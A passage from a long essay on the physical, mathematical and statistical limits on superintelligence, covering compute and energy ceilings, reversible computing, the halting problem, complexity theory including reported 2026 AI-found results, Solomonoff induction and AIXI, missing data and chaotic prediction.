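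Software has the most room for improvement. The estimate uses about 10^24 operations for a human lifetime of learning and a guess of 10^29 for training GPT-6, which did not exist yet. If operations are equally useful in both, the model learns 100,000 times less efficiently than a person, so there are at least 5 orders of magnitude of possible improvement. People are not perfect learners either, since they spend little of their lives in focused study and evolution never optimised their brains for it. Davidson estimates that this adds another 4 to 12 orders of magnitude, for a total of 9 to 17 and a midpoint of 13.

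13 + 6 + 5 = 24 orders of magnitude, using energy collected on Earth

13 + 6 + 14 = 33 orders of magnitude, using all the Sun's output

The first total is a factor of a trillion trillion. If growth continued at the tenfold yearly rate that Genewein and colleagues estimate, it would reach that total in 24 years.

Davidson and colleagues call this a rough research note, and some parts are much better supported than others. The Sun's output has been measured and Landauer's limit is established physics, but the hundredfold growth in AI's share of electricity is a guess about economics. The 3,000-fold growth in energy on Earth is physically possible, but the total would equal more than a quarter of the sunlight that reaches the planet. Solar panels that turned half the light into electricity would have to cover more than half the globe to supply it.

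The figure of ten erasures per operation is harder to judge, because it comes from counting the bits that go in and out, and real circuits do much more than that. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the energy efficiency of CMOS microprocessors*, modelled the kind of chip that everyone now uses. They assumed 30 to 3,000 transistor switches per operation, each using between ten and a few hundred times Landauer's limit, and added the energy for charging the wires between transistors. Their median ceiling for 16-bit arithmetic is about 200 times the energy efficiency of Nvidia's H100 chip, with a plausible range of 50 to 1,000 times. Davidson and colleagues accept this figure, as 2 orders of magnitude, for chips of the present type, so their other 4 orders of magnitude depend on a technology that nobody has yet designed.

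Ho and colleagues calculate that a training run with chips 200 times as energy-efficient as current ones, using as much energy as the world used in 2021, could perform about 10^35 operations, ten billion times as many as the training of GPT-4.

A comment under the post *The next AI winter will be due to energy costs* assumes that an operation takes a million erasures, far more than Forethought's ten, and calculates that a games console could improve by only about three orders of magnitude. The commenter goes on to question that assumption. Using a million erasures in Forethought's calculation would cut the room for better chips from 6.5 orders of magnitude to 1.5. Ten is much easier to defend as the minimum for any irreversible machine, because no physical law requires the other 999,990, but it is very optimistic as a forecast of what engineers will reach.

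People similarly disagree about how close the brain is to the thermodynamic limit. Yudkowsky said in 2021 that it was about six orders of magnitude short of that limit. The blogger Jacob Cannell objected that a synapse does analogue multiplication, which needs far more energy than a simple switch, and that wiring uses most of the energy anyway. *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* disputes Cannell's argument. Both sides accept the same formula but disagree about how many erasures a unit of thinking requires, which the formula doesn't specify.

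The software figure isn't based on physics. Its range of 9 to 17 orders of magnitude is enough by itself to spread the Earth-based total from 20 to 28. The range could easily be wider, because Bostrom's two estimates of the brain's computing power differed by a factor of a thousand, which alone would shift the comparison with human learning by 3 orders of magnitude. No known law limits how much better than a brain a learning algorithm could be. There may be mathematical limits, but we can't derive them from thermodynamics.

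Physics will not stop AI anywhere near its present level, and it leaves room for many orders of magnitude more computation. The figure of thirty-three is the sum of one well-established number and several uncertain ones. It also measures effective compute, and nobody knows how much more capable a mind becomes with each extra factor of ten.

### Large minds are slow minds

Light takes about 43 milliseconds to cross a planet the size of the Earth. If a planet-sized computer consisted of one-gigahertz processors, each would complete about 43 million cycles before a message from the far side could reach it.

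Sandberg measures the problem by dividing the time a signal takes to cross the system by the time one basic step takes. For a human brain, this ratio is about 1. Nerve signals travel at only around 100 metres per second, but neurons are slow too and the brain is small. For a 1999 microprocessor, the ratio was a hundredth or less. For Lloyd's laptop, which is only ten centimetres across, it is about ten billion.

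He then asks how big a mind could be and still act as one. People take about a tenth of a second to pull their thoughts together, and light travels 30,000 kilometres in that time. A mind that thought at human speed could therefore span more than two Earth diameters before delays began to slow it. A speed superintelligence that thought a million times faster would have a proportionally smaller limit of 30 metres, about the size of a building.

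In a later blog post, *Just how efficient can a Jupiter brain be?*, Sandberg applied the same reasoning to the hardware. If parts exchange a signal on every step and each step takes a nanosecond, they must lie within centimetres of each other. If each step takes a femtosecond (a millionth of a nanosecond), the distance shrinks to about a tenth of a micrometre. A system with a radius of 6,000 kilometres can synchronise all its parts only about 25 times a second.

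A larger mind is still possible, but only if it is organized in layers. Small clusters work at full speed on whatever they can settle locally. Groups of clusters exchange results less often, larger groups less often still, and the whole mind makes joint decisions at the slowest rate. Sandberg observes that people already work a little like this. Fast, low-level systems in the brain handle most perception and movement, while conscious thought lags several hundred milliseconds behind but seems to be in control. A planet-sized mind could have many more layers. The outside world might seem frozen to its individual parts but seem to move at a comfortable pace to the mind as a whole.

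A very large mind with fast parts must let those parts act for long stretches without instructions from the rest. This is one of the firmer predictions about the structure of such a mind, since it requires no guess about the mind's goals or materials. Whether the result is one mind or a society depends partly on definition. DeepMind's definition counts a collective of millions of copies as a single system, so the result could still be one superintelligence.

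Heat pushes designers in the opposite direction from delay. A ball of computing material makes heat throughout its volume and loses it only through its surface, so it gets hotter as it grows. If it cools only by glowing, its greatest radius is

R = 3σT⁴/P

where σ is the Stefan–Boltzmann constant, T the highest temperature it can stand and P the heat made per cubic metre. Sandberg's post allows 3,600 kelvins, about the most that molecular matter can take. At 100 watts per cubic centimetre, in the region of a modern processor, the ball can't be more than 29 centimetres in radius. If it makes only as much heat as brain tissue, it can reach 2 kilometres. Pumped coolant helps, but the pipes use up space, and the share of the volume left for computing falls as the system grows.

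As an example design, Sandberg sketched a brain called Zeus, a sphere of nearly solid diamond with a radius of 9,000 kilometres and 1.8 times the mass of the Earth. A diamond ball much larger than this would collapse under its own weight. Long-distance wiring takes up about 2,200 times as much room as the processors, so the processors form a skin 1,350 metres thick around an interior full of connections. Zeus runs at 4 kelvins, where it can radiate only 10 gigawatts, enough for 2.6 × 10^32 bit erasures per second. An ideal computer at room temperature could erase bits at the same rate using 750 gigawatts, so Zeus can erase very few bits for its size.

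His second design, Uranos, is a swarm of separate machines around a star, at the Earth's distance from the Sun. With a large part of a star's power and plenty of surface, it can erase tens of trillions of times as many bits as Zeus. It is less unified than Zeus, because an average message between distant machines takes 11 minutes. The blog post notes that processors "tend to be hot and small" and concludes that planet-sized computers, if anyone builds them, will either consist mostly of passive storage or compute reversibly.

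### Computing without erasing

A reversible computer never merges two states into one, so Landauer's limit does not apply to its steps. In 1973 the physicist Charles Bennett showed that such a machine can carry out any computation.

A computer can avoid erasing information if it keeps enough to run every step backwards. An ordinary AND gate takes two bits and outputs one, which is 1 only if both inputs are 1. If the output is 0, any of three inputs could have produced it. The Toffoli gate takes three bits, passes the first two through unchanged, and flips the third only if the first two are both 1. If the third bit starts as 0, it ends as the AND of the first two, and all the inputs can still be recovered. A long computation made of such gates leaves many intermediate results in memory. The machine copies the answer into blank memory and then runs the whole computation backwards, which clears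 the intermediate results without erasing information. According to Sandberg, the extra time and memory needed are modest.

Real circuits also lose energy to electrical resistance, and they lose less if the voltages change gradually. Quanta Magazine (2025) reports that Hannah Earley, a co-founder of Vaire Computing, calculated exactly how the heat from a reversible computer falls as it slows down. She told FirstPrinciples that, as a rule of thumb, halving the clock speed cuts the power to a quarter. Two chips at half speed can then do the work of one at full speed with half the electricity, provided the job splits into parallel parts and the buyer can afford the second chip.

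Heat limits the size of a very large computer, so it can do more computing in total if its circuits run slower. Sandberg's post starts from a ball of fast circuits that overheats beyond a radius of 470 metres. Circuits slowed to 3% of full speed give off a thousandth of the heat, so the ball can be a thousand times wider and do about thirty million times as much computing in total. The smaller, faster ball is better only when an answer has to come quickly.

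The hardware of 2025 and 2026 is far from this. Vaire, founded in London in 2021, is one of the companies trying to sell reversible computing. Earley told eeNews Europe that its first test chip combined a resonator to recycle energy with deliberately simple logic, namely shift registers and adders. The company said early tests pointed to halving the electricity used for many computations, but nobody outside it had verified this when Kahn (2025) reported it in *Fortune*. Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy* reported that the chip, called Ice River, used about 30% less energy in an August 2025 test than a regular chip doing the same computation. In April 2026, Peddie's *Vaire Computing bets on reversible chips* still described the early silicon as a proof of concept. That September, t3n's *Chips mit recycelter Energie* (2026) called the latest component promising but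 said more demonstrators were needed. Vaire professes a "deep belief that all computation will be reversible in 15 years", though it has a commercial interest in saying so.

Ice River's 30% energy saving is about 0.15 of an order of magnitude, while Forethought estimated that present chips use 6.5 orders of magnitude more energy than the Landauer limit. Ice River therefore shows that a chip can recover energy in practice, but it gives almost no evidence about whether a chip could ever go below that limit. The theoretical case that one could is good, since no known law prevents it, but the engineering may turn out to be hopeless.

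Even perfect reversible hardware would have to erase some information. Error correction does so because it turns several wrong states into one right state. Higher energy barriers between 0 and 1 can make errors from heat as rare as a designer likes, but not errors from cosmic rays. The erasure that comes from observing the outside world is harder to avoid. A mind can undo its own calculations because it knows how it did them, but it can't reverse the weather to clear its observations of the weather from memory. If it keeps observing, its finite memory fills up, and it must then erase old information as fast as it takes in new, dissipating at least kT ln 2 of energy per bit.

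## Finding the mathematical ceilings

Mathematics limits what a mind can do with the number of steps that physics allows it. Some of these mathematical limits are proved, so no discovery will ever lift them. Others are only conjectured: experts widely believe them, but nobody has a proof. In October 2026, AI systems showed that one of the most widely used conjectured limits was false.

### A question no program can always answer

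In 1936 the mathematician Alan Turing proved that no program can solve the halting problem, which is to tell whether any given program will finish or run forever.

1. Suppose someone has written a program H that takes the text of any program, together with an input, and always outputs correctly whether that program would halt.
2. A programmer uses H to build another program, C. Given the text of a program, C runs H to find out whether that program would halt with its own text as input. If H outputs "yes", C loops for ever. If H outputs "no", C stops.
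3. The programmer now gives C its own text. If H outputs that C will halt, C loops. If H outputs that C will loop, C halts.
4. H is wrong either way, so H cannot exist.

The proof holds however H works and however clever it is. A superintelligence running on a computer is a program, so it can't do what H was supposed to do. It could avoid this limit only by using a physical process that no computer can simulate, and physicists don't know of one.

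The same trick works for many other questions about software. A programmer can change any program so that it deletes a certain file just before it halts and at no other time. Anyone who could always tell whether a program will delete that file could then solve the halting problem. So no mind can have a test of this kind that works on all software.

But the theorem rules out only a method that is right in every case. People can tell that many particular programs will halt, and a superintelligence could presumably do so for far more. It could even avoid ever being wrong, as long as it sometimes answered "don't know". For a machine with finite memory, waiting long enough would settle the question. A machine with 1,000 bits of memory has 2^1000 possible states, so if it runs for more steps than that, it must have repeated a state and will never halt. But Lloyd's one-kilogram "ultimate laptop"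 would need about 10^250 seconds to take that many steps.

### Truths without proofs

Kurt Gödel published his first incompleteness theorem in 1931. It applies to any set of axioms that a program can list, is rich enough for ordinary arithmetic and contains no contradiction. For every such set, there is a true statement about whole numbers that nobody can prove from the axioms.

Turing's result shows why. Suppose that for every program that runs for ever, the axioms could prove that it does. Someone could then run any program while searching through all possible proofs in order of length. Eventually either the program would halt or the search would find a proof that it never will. (The proof could not be wrong, because if the program did halt, the completed run would contradict it.) This would solve the halting problem, which Turing showed is impossible, so some program must run for ever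 without the axioms being able to prove that it does.

Gödel's theorem gives no reason to expect machines to be worse at mathematics than people, and it doesn't show that minds are machines either. The philosopher J. R. Lucas, and later the physicist Roger Penrose, argued that no machine can equal a human mind, because humans can see that the theorem's unprovable statements are true. But people can see this only if they know that the axioms are consistent. Nobody could be sure of that for axioms complicated enough to describe a human mathematician, and human mathematicians do contradict themselves.

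Gödel's incompleteness theorem doesn't show that any particular famous problem is out of reach. Nobody could rule out that the Riemann hypothesis was true but unprovable from the usual axioms until Alpöge and Claude proved it in November 2026. A mathematician can also settle an unprovable statement by adopting a new axiom, although other unprovable statements will remain. The length of proofs is probably a greater obstacle for a superintelligence. No program can calculate, from the length of a theorem, a limit on the length of its shortest proof, so for some short theorems even the shortest proof is too long for anyone to write down.

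### Problems proved to need exponential time

Computer scientists judge a method by how its number of steps grows with the size of the input, n. A method runs in polynomial time if that number grows no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n³. The yes-or-no problems that such methods can solve form the complexity class P. A method whose steps grow like 2^n takes exponential time. For n = 100, n³ is a million and 2^n is about 10^30.

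Some problems provably have no polynomial-time method. Nielsen's 1998 comment on Vinge's singularity gave the example of Succinct Circuit Value. A circuit here is a network of simple logic gates, and its output is easy to find by working through the gates in order. In the succinct version, the circuit is too big to write out, so the input is a short set of rules for finding any gate's type and which gates feed into it from the gate's number. A few pages of rules can describe a circuit with 2^200 gates. Lloyd's ultimate laptop would take about 94 years to work through that many gates one at a time.

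Computer scientists show that no method is fundamentally better by adding a time limit to Turing's argument. Imagine a program D that takes the text of any program, n characters long, and runs that program on its own text for up to 2^n steps. D then outputs the opposite of the answer it got. Suppose a faster program, Q, always gave the same answers as D within 2^n steps. Given Q's text, D would run Q to the end and output the opposite of Q's answer, so the two would disagree. D's task therefore takes more than 2^n steps.

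A long run of a computer is equivalent to a huge, very repetitive circuit, and a repetitive circuit has a short description. A polynomial-time method for Succinct Circuit Value could therefore do D's task far too quickly. The argument covers computers in which each step is determined by the one before. It doesn't directly apply to machines that use random numbers or quantum effects, although few experts expect those to help much here.

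### Where P versus NP stands

Most hard problems that people care about belong to a different class, called NP. It consists of yes-or-no problems where every "yes" has a short proof that a computer can check in polynomial time. One example is the travelling salesman problem, which is to decide whether any round trip through a list of cities is no longer than a given length. Finding such a route may be hard, but anyone can check one by adding up the distances.

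Every problem in P is also in NP. The P versus NP question is whether the two classes are the same. The travelling salesman problem is one of many NP-complete problems, so a polynomial-time method for it would give one for every problem in NP. If P and NP differ, no mind that computes in the ordinary way can have such a method. If they are the same, a superintelligence might find one, and finding a mathematical proof of reasonable length might then be little harder than checking it.

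The P versus NP question remained open on 3 December 2026, when Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* noted that the Clay Mathematics Institute still listed it as unsolved. The closest recent result concerns circuits that only add and multiply. On 23 November, Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of P ≠ NP. They showed that computing the permanent, a quantity calculated from an n-by-n table of numbers, needs circuits of this kind whose size grows faster than any power of n.

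The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) wrote in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that this raised his confidence that P ≠ NP from 95% to 96%. It had been 97% before October. Basu and Sabin (2026) reported speculation about unpublished results in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets*, so the companies may know more than they have published.

### The fall of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

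Aaronson had lowered his figure because of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a stronger claim than P ≠ NP. It concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether any setting of n on/off switches obeys every rule in a list. Each rule names at most three switches (for example, "switch 1 is on, or switch 2 is off, or switch 3 is on"). Trying all the settings takes 2^n steps. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi conjectured that every method needs at least 2^(cn) steps, where c is some fixed number greater than zero. If they are right, better methods could reduce the exponent, but the number of steps would still grow exponentially with n.

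On 26 October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both announced that their AI models had disproved it. Both found methods for 3-SAT that take at most

2^(C × n × log log n / √(log n))

steps, where C is a constant. The number multiplying n gets smaller as n grows and eventually falls below any fixed c, so the hypothesis is false. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) reports that OpenAI also released a proof, of a slightly weaker bound, in the proof-checking language Lean. Not everyone had believed the hypothesis. Ryan Williams, a leading researcher in the field who had long doubted it publicly, said that he felt vindicated (in AFP's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026)).

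*Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation* (Dias and Lima, 2026) explains one of OpenAI's methods with three switches and two rules: "switch 1 or switch 2 is on" and "switch 2 or switch 3 is on". The method counts the settings that obey both rules, and here there are five. If the rules had no switch in common, one could count the settings for each separately and multiply. To separate the rules, the method replaces switch 2 in the second rule with a blend of (1 − T) parts switch 2 and T parts switch 3. The count becomes 5 − 2T. At T = 1, the second rule involves only switch 3, so the count is 3 × 1 = 3. From that value and the slope of the line, −2, one can work back to T = 0, the original puzzle, and get 5. Harder puzzles need many more of these values, and OpenAI's model found a way to get them all in far fewer than 2^n steps when n is large enough.

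"Large enough" here means far larger than any real puzzle. Dias and Lima traced the constants in OpenAI's sharpest proof for puzzles with only a few rules per switch, and found that the proof guarantees an improvement over trying every setting only if the number of switches and rules has more than a billion binary digits. In *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, Majdoddin (2026) improved the details of Anthropic's method and calculated that, in the most favourable case, it starts to beat the best older methods at about 2^420 rules, or about 10^126. The observable universe contains roughly 10^80 atoms. These two methods would therefore not help a superintelligence solve any puzzle it could store, though a much better method may exist.

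The new methods also leave room for a slightly weaker limit. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, recommend returning to a 1990 conjecture, the Satisfiability Hypothesis. It allows the exponent to grow a little more slowly than n, but not as slowly as n^0.99 or any other fixed power below 1. They show that many results that depended on the Exponential Time Hypothesis still hold under this conjecture, with slightly smaller exponents. The new methods don't improve on the best known method for the travelling salesman problem, which takes roughly 2^n steps for n cities, according to Computational Complexity.

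### Other open questions went both ways

October's result does not show that AI will overturn conjectured limits in general. On 24 November, OpenAI released solutions to two problems in linear programming. *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* (Huiberts, 2026) called them the two big open problems in optimization. Linear programming finds the best plan under a set of simple constraints, such as the cheapest diet that provides enough of each nutrient. The permitted plans form a many-sided shape, usually in many dimensions, and if a best plan exists, there is normally one at a corner.

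One of the solutions is a faster kind of algorithm for linear programming. In earlier polynomial-time methods, the number of arithmetic steps depended on how many digits the input numbers had, and the new algorithm removes that dependence. The other solution reveals a limit on the widely used simplex method, which moves from corner to corner along the edges of such a shape. The polynomial Hirsch conjecture held that a fairly short path along the edges joins any two corners, and *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False* (Kalai, 2026) announced that this is not always true. On some shapes, the simplex method must therefore take a very long route, whatever rule is used to choose each edge.

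Matrix multiplication also turned out to be harder than many experts had hoped. The ordinary way to multiply two N-by-N tables of numbers takes about N³ steps. Many experts were confident that the exponent could be lowered almost to 2, but *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (Aaronson, 2026) reports that OpenAI proved the limit is exactly 9/4. Aaronson also wrote in the post that he now felt a proof of P ≠ NP was "not far".

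A conjectured limit on quantum computers also proved true. In *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, Aaronson (2026) explains that the proof rules out a class of very large quantum speed-ups on random data, which most experts had not expected to exist.

### What more computing power would add

Suppose a superintelligence could take 10^32 times as many steps as a present-day computer, close to the 33 orders of magnitude of room that Davidson and colleagues estimated. If a search over n variables takes 2^n steps, the superintelligence could handle only about 106 more variables than the computer, because 10^32 is about 2^106. Each tenfold increase in steps adds about 3.3 variables.

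The same increase has a much larger effect with a different exponent. The table starts from a budget of 2^100 steps, or about 10^30, which is ten times the figure Davidson and colleagues guessed for training GPT-6.

| Steps needed | Largest n with 2^100 steps | Largest n with 10^32 times as many |
|---|---|---|
| 2^n | 100 | 206 |
| 2^(n/2) | 200 | 412 |
| 2^√n | 10,000 | about 42,600 |
| n³ | about 11 billion | about 5 × 10^20 |

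For 2^√n, the extra computing power lets √n rise from 100 to 206.3, so n rises from 10,000 to about 42,600. That adds more than 32,000 variables instead of 106.

Brunner and colleagues list several real problems whose bounds are close to 2^√n, including the travelling salesman problem when the cities are points on a flat map and the distances are straight lines. The problem is easier on a map because the best route through one area depends little on cities far away. When the distances are replaced by arbitrary costs, such as air fares, the best known methods need roughly 2^n steps. A forecaster who knows only that a problem is NP-complete therefore can't tell whether a superintelligence could handle a few hundred variables or tens of thousands.

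### Worst cases and good approximations

Genewein and colleagues object that such limits are a poor guide to what a superintelligence could do in practice. The limits apply to exact answers in the worst case, while good approximations may take little computation. In 1981, for example, Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved that perfect chess play on an n-by-n board takes exponential time, but programs beat every human on the ordinary board without playing perfectly.

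One very large travelling salesman problem supports the objection. On 18 March 2003, Keld Helsgaun found a route of 855,597 units through 24,978 places in Sweden. Eurasia Review reports that by June other researchers had shown that no route could be shorter than 855,528 units, so Helsgaun's was at most 0.01% too long. In May 2004, fourteen months after he found it, they proved that it was the shortest. The whole computation took the equivalent of about 85 years on a single processor. A method that needed 2^n steps for n places would have taken about 10^7519 steps, so this problem was evidently far from the worst case.

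Computer scientists have a partial answer, because for some problems even a good approximation is hard to find. If nobody can find a setting of the switches in a 3-SAT puzzle that obeys every rule, the next aim is to obey as many as possible. When every rule names three different switches, a random setting breaks each rule with probability 1/8, so on average it obeys 87.5% of them. In 1997 Johan Håstad proved that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can guarantee even slightly more than that, including on puzzles where some setting obeys every rule. Brunner and colleagues add that, if the Satisfiability Hypothesis is true, getting above some fixed percentage takes nearly exponential time.

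Such results became stronger in 2026. In *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts*, Gasarch (2026) counts the Unique Games Conjecture among the problems solved that year. Researchers had already worked out its consequences, including one for dividing a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between them. A method from 1995 guarantees about 87.8% of the best possible number of links, and if P ≠ NP, no polynomial-time method can guarantee more.

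Other problems are much easier to approximate. For the travelling salesman problem on a flat map, polynomial-time methods can get within 1% of the shortest route, or within any other percentage chosen in advance. A forecaster therefore has to check each problem to see whether a good approximation takes little computation.

These results answer only the part of the objection that concerns exact answers, and they still cover only worst cases. Quanta Magazine's *Complexity Theory’s 50-Year Journey to the Limits of Knowledge* (2023) describes how researchers separately study how often problems are hard, assuming some really are. Predicting how a protein folds is NP-complete in simplified models, but AlphaFold predicts the structures of many real proteins well. That may be partly because evolution favours proteins that fold reliably. People who design codes instead look for cases that are as hard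 as possible. A worst-case limit is therefore more relevant to a superintelligence trying to break a code than to one designing a drug, but even a proof that P ≠ NP would not show that any code now in use is safe.

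## Finding the limits of learning and prediction

Even a mind with unlimited computing power would have to learn about the world from evidence, and sometimes the evidence does not contain the answer. Learning theory describes the best that any mind could do with what it has observed, and shows where more intelligence would make no difference.

### The best possible learner

In the 1960s the American mathematician Ray Solomonoff worked out how a mind with unlimited computation should predict a stream of 0s and 1s. The mind considers every program that could be producing the stream and gives each a starting weight of 2^−L, where L is the program's length in bits, so each extra bit halves the weight. When a digit arrives, the mind discards every program that would have produced the other digit. To predict the next digit, it adds up the weights of the surviving programs that output 0 next, and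 does the same for those that output 1.

Suppose the first six digits are 010101. A 10-bit program that alternates 0 and 1 forever fits them, and so does a 20-bit program that alternates for six digits and then prints only 1s. The shorter program has 1,024 (2^10) times the weight of the longer one. If no other programs fit the digits, the mind would give a probability of 1,024/1,025, about 99.9%, that the next digit is 0.

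This method, Solomonoff induction, can make only a limited number of mistakes. Let K be the stream's Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that produces the whole stream.

1. The starting weights of all the programs add up to at most 1.
2. Whenever the mind predicts wrongly, the programs on the wrong side had at least half of the remaining weight, and the mind now discards them.
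3. After m mistakes, the remaining weight is therefore at most 2^−m.
4. The mind never discards the correct program, whose weight is 2^−K.
5. So m cannot be greater than K.

If a million-bit program describes everything a mind will ever observe, the mind makes at most a million wrong predictions, even if it makes a trillion in total. But *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) points out that this bound doesn't limit the errors of a mind that makes fewer predictions in its life than the program has bits.

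Solomonoff also proved a bound for worlds that involve chance. Let p be the mind's probability that the next digit is 1, and q the true probability. If K is now the length of the shortest program that calculates the true probabilities, then

expected sum of (p − q)² over all predictions ≤ (ln 2 / 2) × K

The total error over all future predictions is therefore finite, at about 0.35 for each bit of K, so large errors must become rarer over time. A mind that watches repeated tosses of a biased coin will soon learn the odds almost exactly, but it still can't know how the next toss will land.

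Genewein and colleagues add that no other method makes fewer mistakes on average over all computable worlds, with simpler worlds given more weight. A mind that starts with the right assumptions about a particular world can do better there, as a newborn foal does when it stands within hours.

### From prediction to action

In 2000 the computer scientist Marcus Hutter extended Solomonoff's method from prediction to action. His model, AIXI, is an agent with unlimited computation that learns and acts optimally on average over all computable worlds. It works like this:

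1. AIXI considers every computable world. Each is a program that takes in the agent's actions and gives out observations, along with a number called the reward.
2. It gives simpler worlds more weight, as in Solomonoff induction.
3. After each observation, it raises the weight of worlds that made the observation likely and lowers the weight of the others.
4. For every possible plan, it works out the expected reward in each world and averages these using the weights. It takes the first action of the best plan, observes what happens, and goes back to step 3.

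AIXI needs no separate instruction to explore, because an action that would reveal something useful raises the expected reward of plans that include it. AIXI's designer still has to choose how much weight to give rewards in the distant future.

Hutter and Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, turned this into a measure of intelligence:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^−K(μ) × V(π, μ)

Here Υ is the score of an agent π. The sum runs over all computable worlds μ, K(μ) is the length of the shortest description of μ, and V is the reward the agent can expect there, on a scale from 0 to 1. A perfect result adds 1/8 to the score in a world with a 3-bit description, but only 1/8,192 in one with a 13-bit description. AIXI has the highest possible score because it maximises this sum. It is not necessarily the best agent in every world, though, and a superintelligence would only need to do well in ours.

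### Why AIXI is a weak ceiling

No physical machine can implement AIXI, because calculating the weights requires determining which programs eventually produce an output, and that would mean solving the halting problem. Programs can get closer to AIXI with more computing power, but according to Genewein and colleagues, brute-force programs need very rapidly growing resources to keep improving steadily. The best mind that physics allows might therefore score far below AIXI.

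AIXI also cannot represent itself as a machine in the world that someone could unplug. It considers only computable worlds, and AIXI is not computable, so none of them contains AIXI or a rival like it. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans et al., 2025) extends the theory to agents that model a world containing themselves and possibly other universal agents. This makes the theory more useful to forecasters, because a real superintelligence might well have rivals of similar ability.

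The third objection, which Hutter helped to make, is the most damaging. A program's length depends on the programming language, or more exactly on the reference machine that runs it. This matters little for prediction. A program of fixed length can translate one language into another, so changing the language adds at most a fixed number of mistakes. Leike and Hutter showed that AIXI has no such guarantee.

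The choice of language for describing possible worlds can make AIXI follow any rule of behaviour, such as "always press the left button". In some languages, a very short program describes a world that behaves normally while the agent presses left, but gives no reward ever again once it presses anything else. Leike and Hutter call this outcome hell. AIXI gives that world so much weight that it keeps pressing left unless it expects almost no reward from doing so. Only pressing another button could show AIXI whether it is in that world or an ordinary one. As long as it presses left, both worlds produce the same observations, so their relative weights never change and experience can't correct AIXI's behaviour.

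An AIXI built on one language can therefore score close to the lowest possible when measured in another, and any computable behaviour can score close to the highest with a suitable choice of language. Leike and Hutter concluded that the Legg–Hutter score is "entirely subjective". The languages in their proofs are contrived, and making AIXI explore more reduces the problem, but nobody has found a neutral language. Solomonoff's bound on prediction errors is less affected by this problem. AIXI is better understood as a precise description of what ideal learning might mean than as a limit like the speed of light.

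### Evidence that nobody has

Real evidence often leaves possibilities tied in the same way. The economists Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, give the example of people who don't answer surveys. Suppose a share p of the people in a survey answer, and their average answer is m on a scale from 0 to 1. The others could have any average from 0 to 1, so the average for everyone lies between

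m × p and m × p + (1 − p)

The width of this range is 1 − p, the share of people who did not answer. In a US poll from May 2024, 54.4% of respondents supported Donald Trump, but the response rate was below 1.4%. From the data alone, his support could have been anywhere between 0.7% and 99.4%. Contacting a hundred times as many people would not have narrowed the range if the response rate had stayed the same.

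Pollsters get a single figure by assuming that people who don't respond are like similar people who do. AIXI would get one by favouring simpler worlds among those that fit the data equally well. Dominitz and Manski object to this too, because they know of no serious reason to believe that simpler worlds are more likely to be real.

Medicine has the same problem, since no doctor can see how the same patient fares both with and without a treatment. An ideal randomised trial solves this for the average effect by assigning the treatment at random, but in real trials some patients drop out or don't take their pills.

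The formula for the range applies to every mind. Dominitz and Manski also doubt that AI of the present kind will handle missing data better than people do, but this claim is much weaker. It is based mainly on published machine-learning methods, which usually fill gaps by assuming that data are missing at random, and Dominitz and Manski concede that a future AI might find an approach no human would imagine. A superintelligence could also collect a different kind of data, for example by following up the people who didn't respond. The limit applies to what one set of data implies, and a cleverer mind would be better at deciding what to collect next.

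Collecting evidence takes time. Suppose a mind is considering a million possible explanations for a disease, and each experiment takes a month and answers one yes-or-no question. At best, twenty answers are enough to pick out the right explanation, because 2^20 is slightly more than a million. The experiments take twenty months if the mind runs them one after another. If it can design all twenty in advance and has enough laboratories, it can run them at the same time and finish in one month, but it can't finish sooner unless it finds a quicker experiment.

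### Twelve bounces of a pinball

In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially, so even excellent measurements soon stop being useful for prediction. AI Impacts' *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* considers a mind limited only by the laws of physics, with as much memory and computing power as they allow. If chaos prevents this mind from predicting something, less capable minds can't predict it either.

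Heninger (2023), in *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, considered a ball bouncing without friction between three round discs, each 2 centimetres in radius and at least 5 centimetres from the others. If the ball arrives slightly off course, it hits a slightly different part of the curved edge and leaves at a different angle. By the time it reaches the next disc, the error has grown by a factor of at least 2 × 5/2 = 5. An initial error the width of an atom, 10^−10 metres, therefore reaches 2.4 centimetres after twelve bounces. That is more than the radius of a disc, so nobody can tell whether the ball will hit the next one.

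| Error in the starting position | Bounces until the error reaches 2.4 cm |
|---|---|
| 1 millimetre | 2 |
| 1 micrometre | 6 |
| The width of an atom | 12 |
| The Planck length (1.6 × 10^−35 metres) | 47 |

Each tenfold gain in precision extends the forecast by about 1.4 bounces. The last row is only for comparison, because quantum mechanics doesn't allow anything like that precision. Fixing the ball's position more tightly than an atom's width makes its speed less certain, so the forecast fails after a similar number of bounces. A full quantum calculation would give only the odds of finding the ball in each place.

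Heninger explains that professional pinball players catch the ball with the flippers and aim it up ramps that bring it back to them, which keeps it away from the chaotic part of the table. A reader of *superintelligence is not omniscience*, the LessWrong version of the AI Impacts essay, made a similar point about superintelligence, that a capable planner would choose plans that don't depend on predicting unpredictable things. The post *chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* accepts that chaos sets real limits but argues that they would not stop a superintelligence from outsmarting humanity. Chaos limits forecasts more than it limits achievements, but a planner can't always avoid it. For example, a farmer who needs to know whether it will rain on a certain day next month can't avoid the chaos in the weather.

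### How far ahead anyone can forecast the weather

The limit for weather is less certain than the limit for pinball. *What is the predictability limit of midlatitude weather?* (Zhang and Emanuel, 2019) puts the range of skilful day-to-day forecasts at about 10 days. It found that cutting the error in the starting data tenfold would extend that range by up to 5 days, which implies that errors double about every day and a half.

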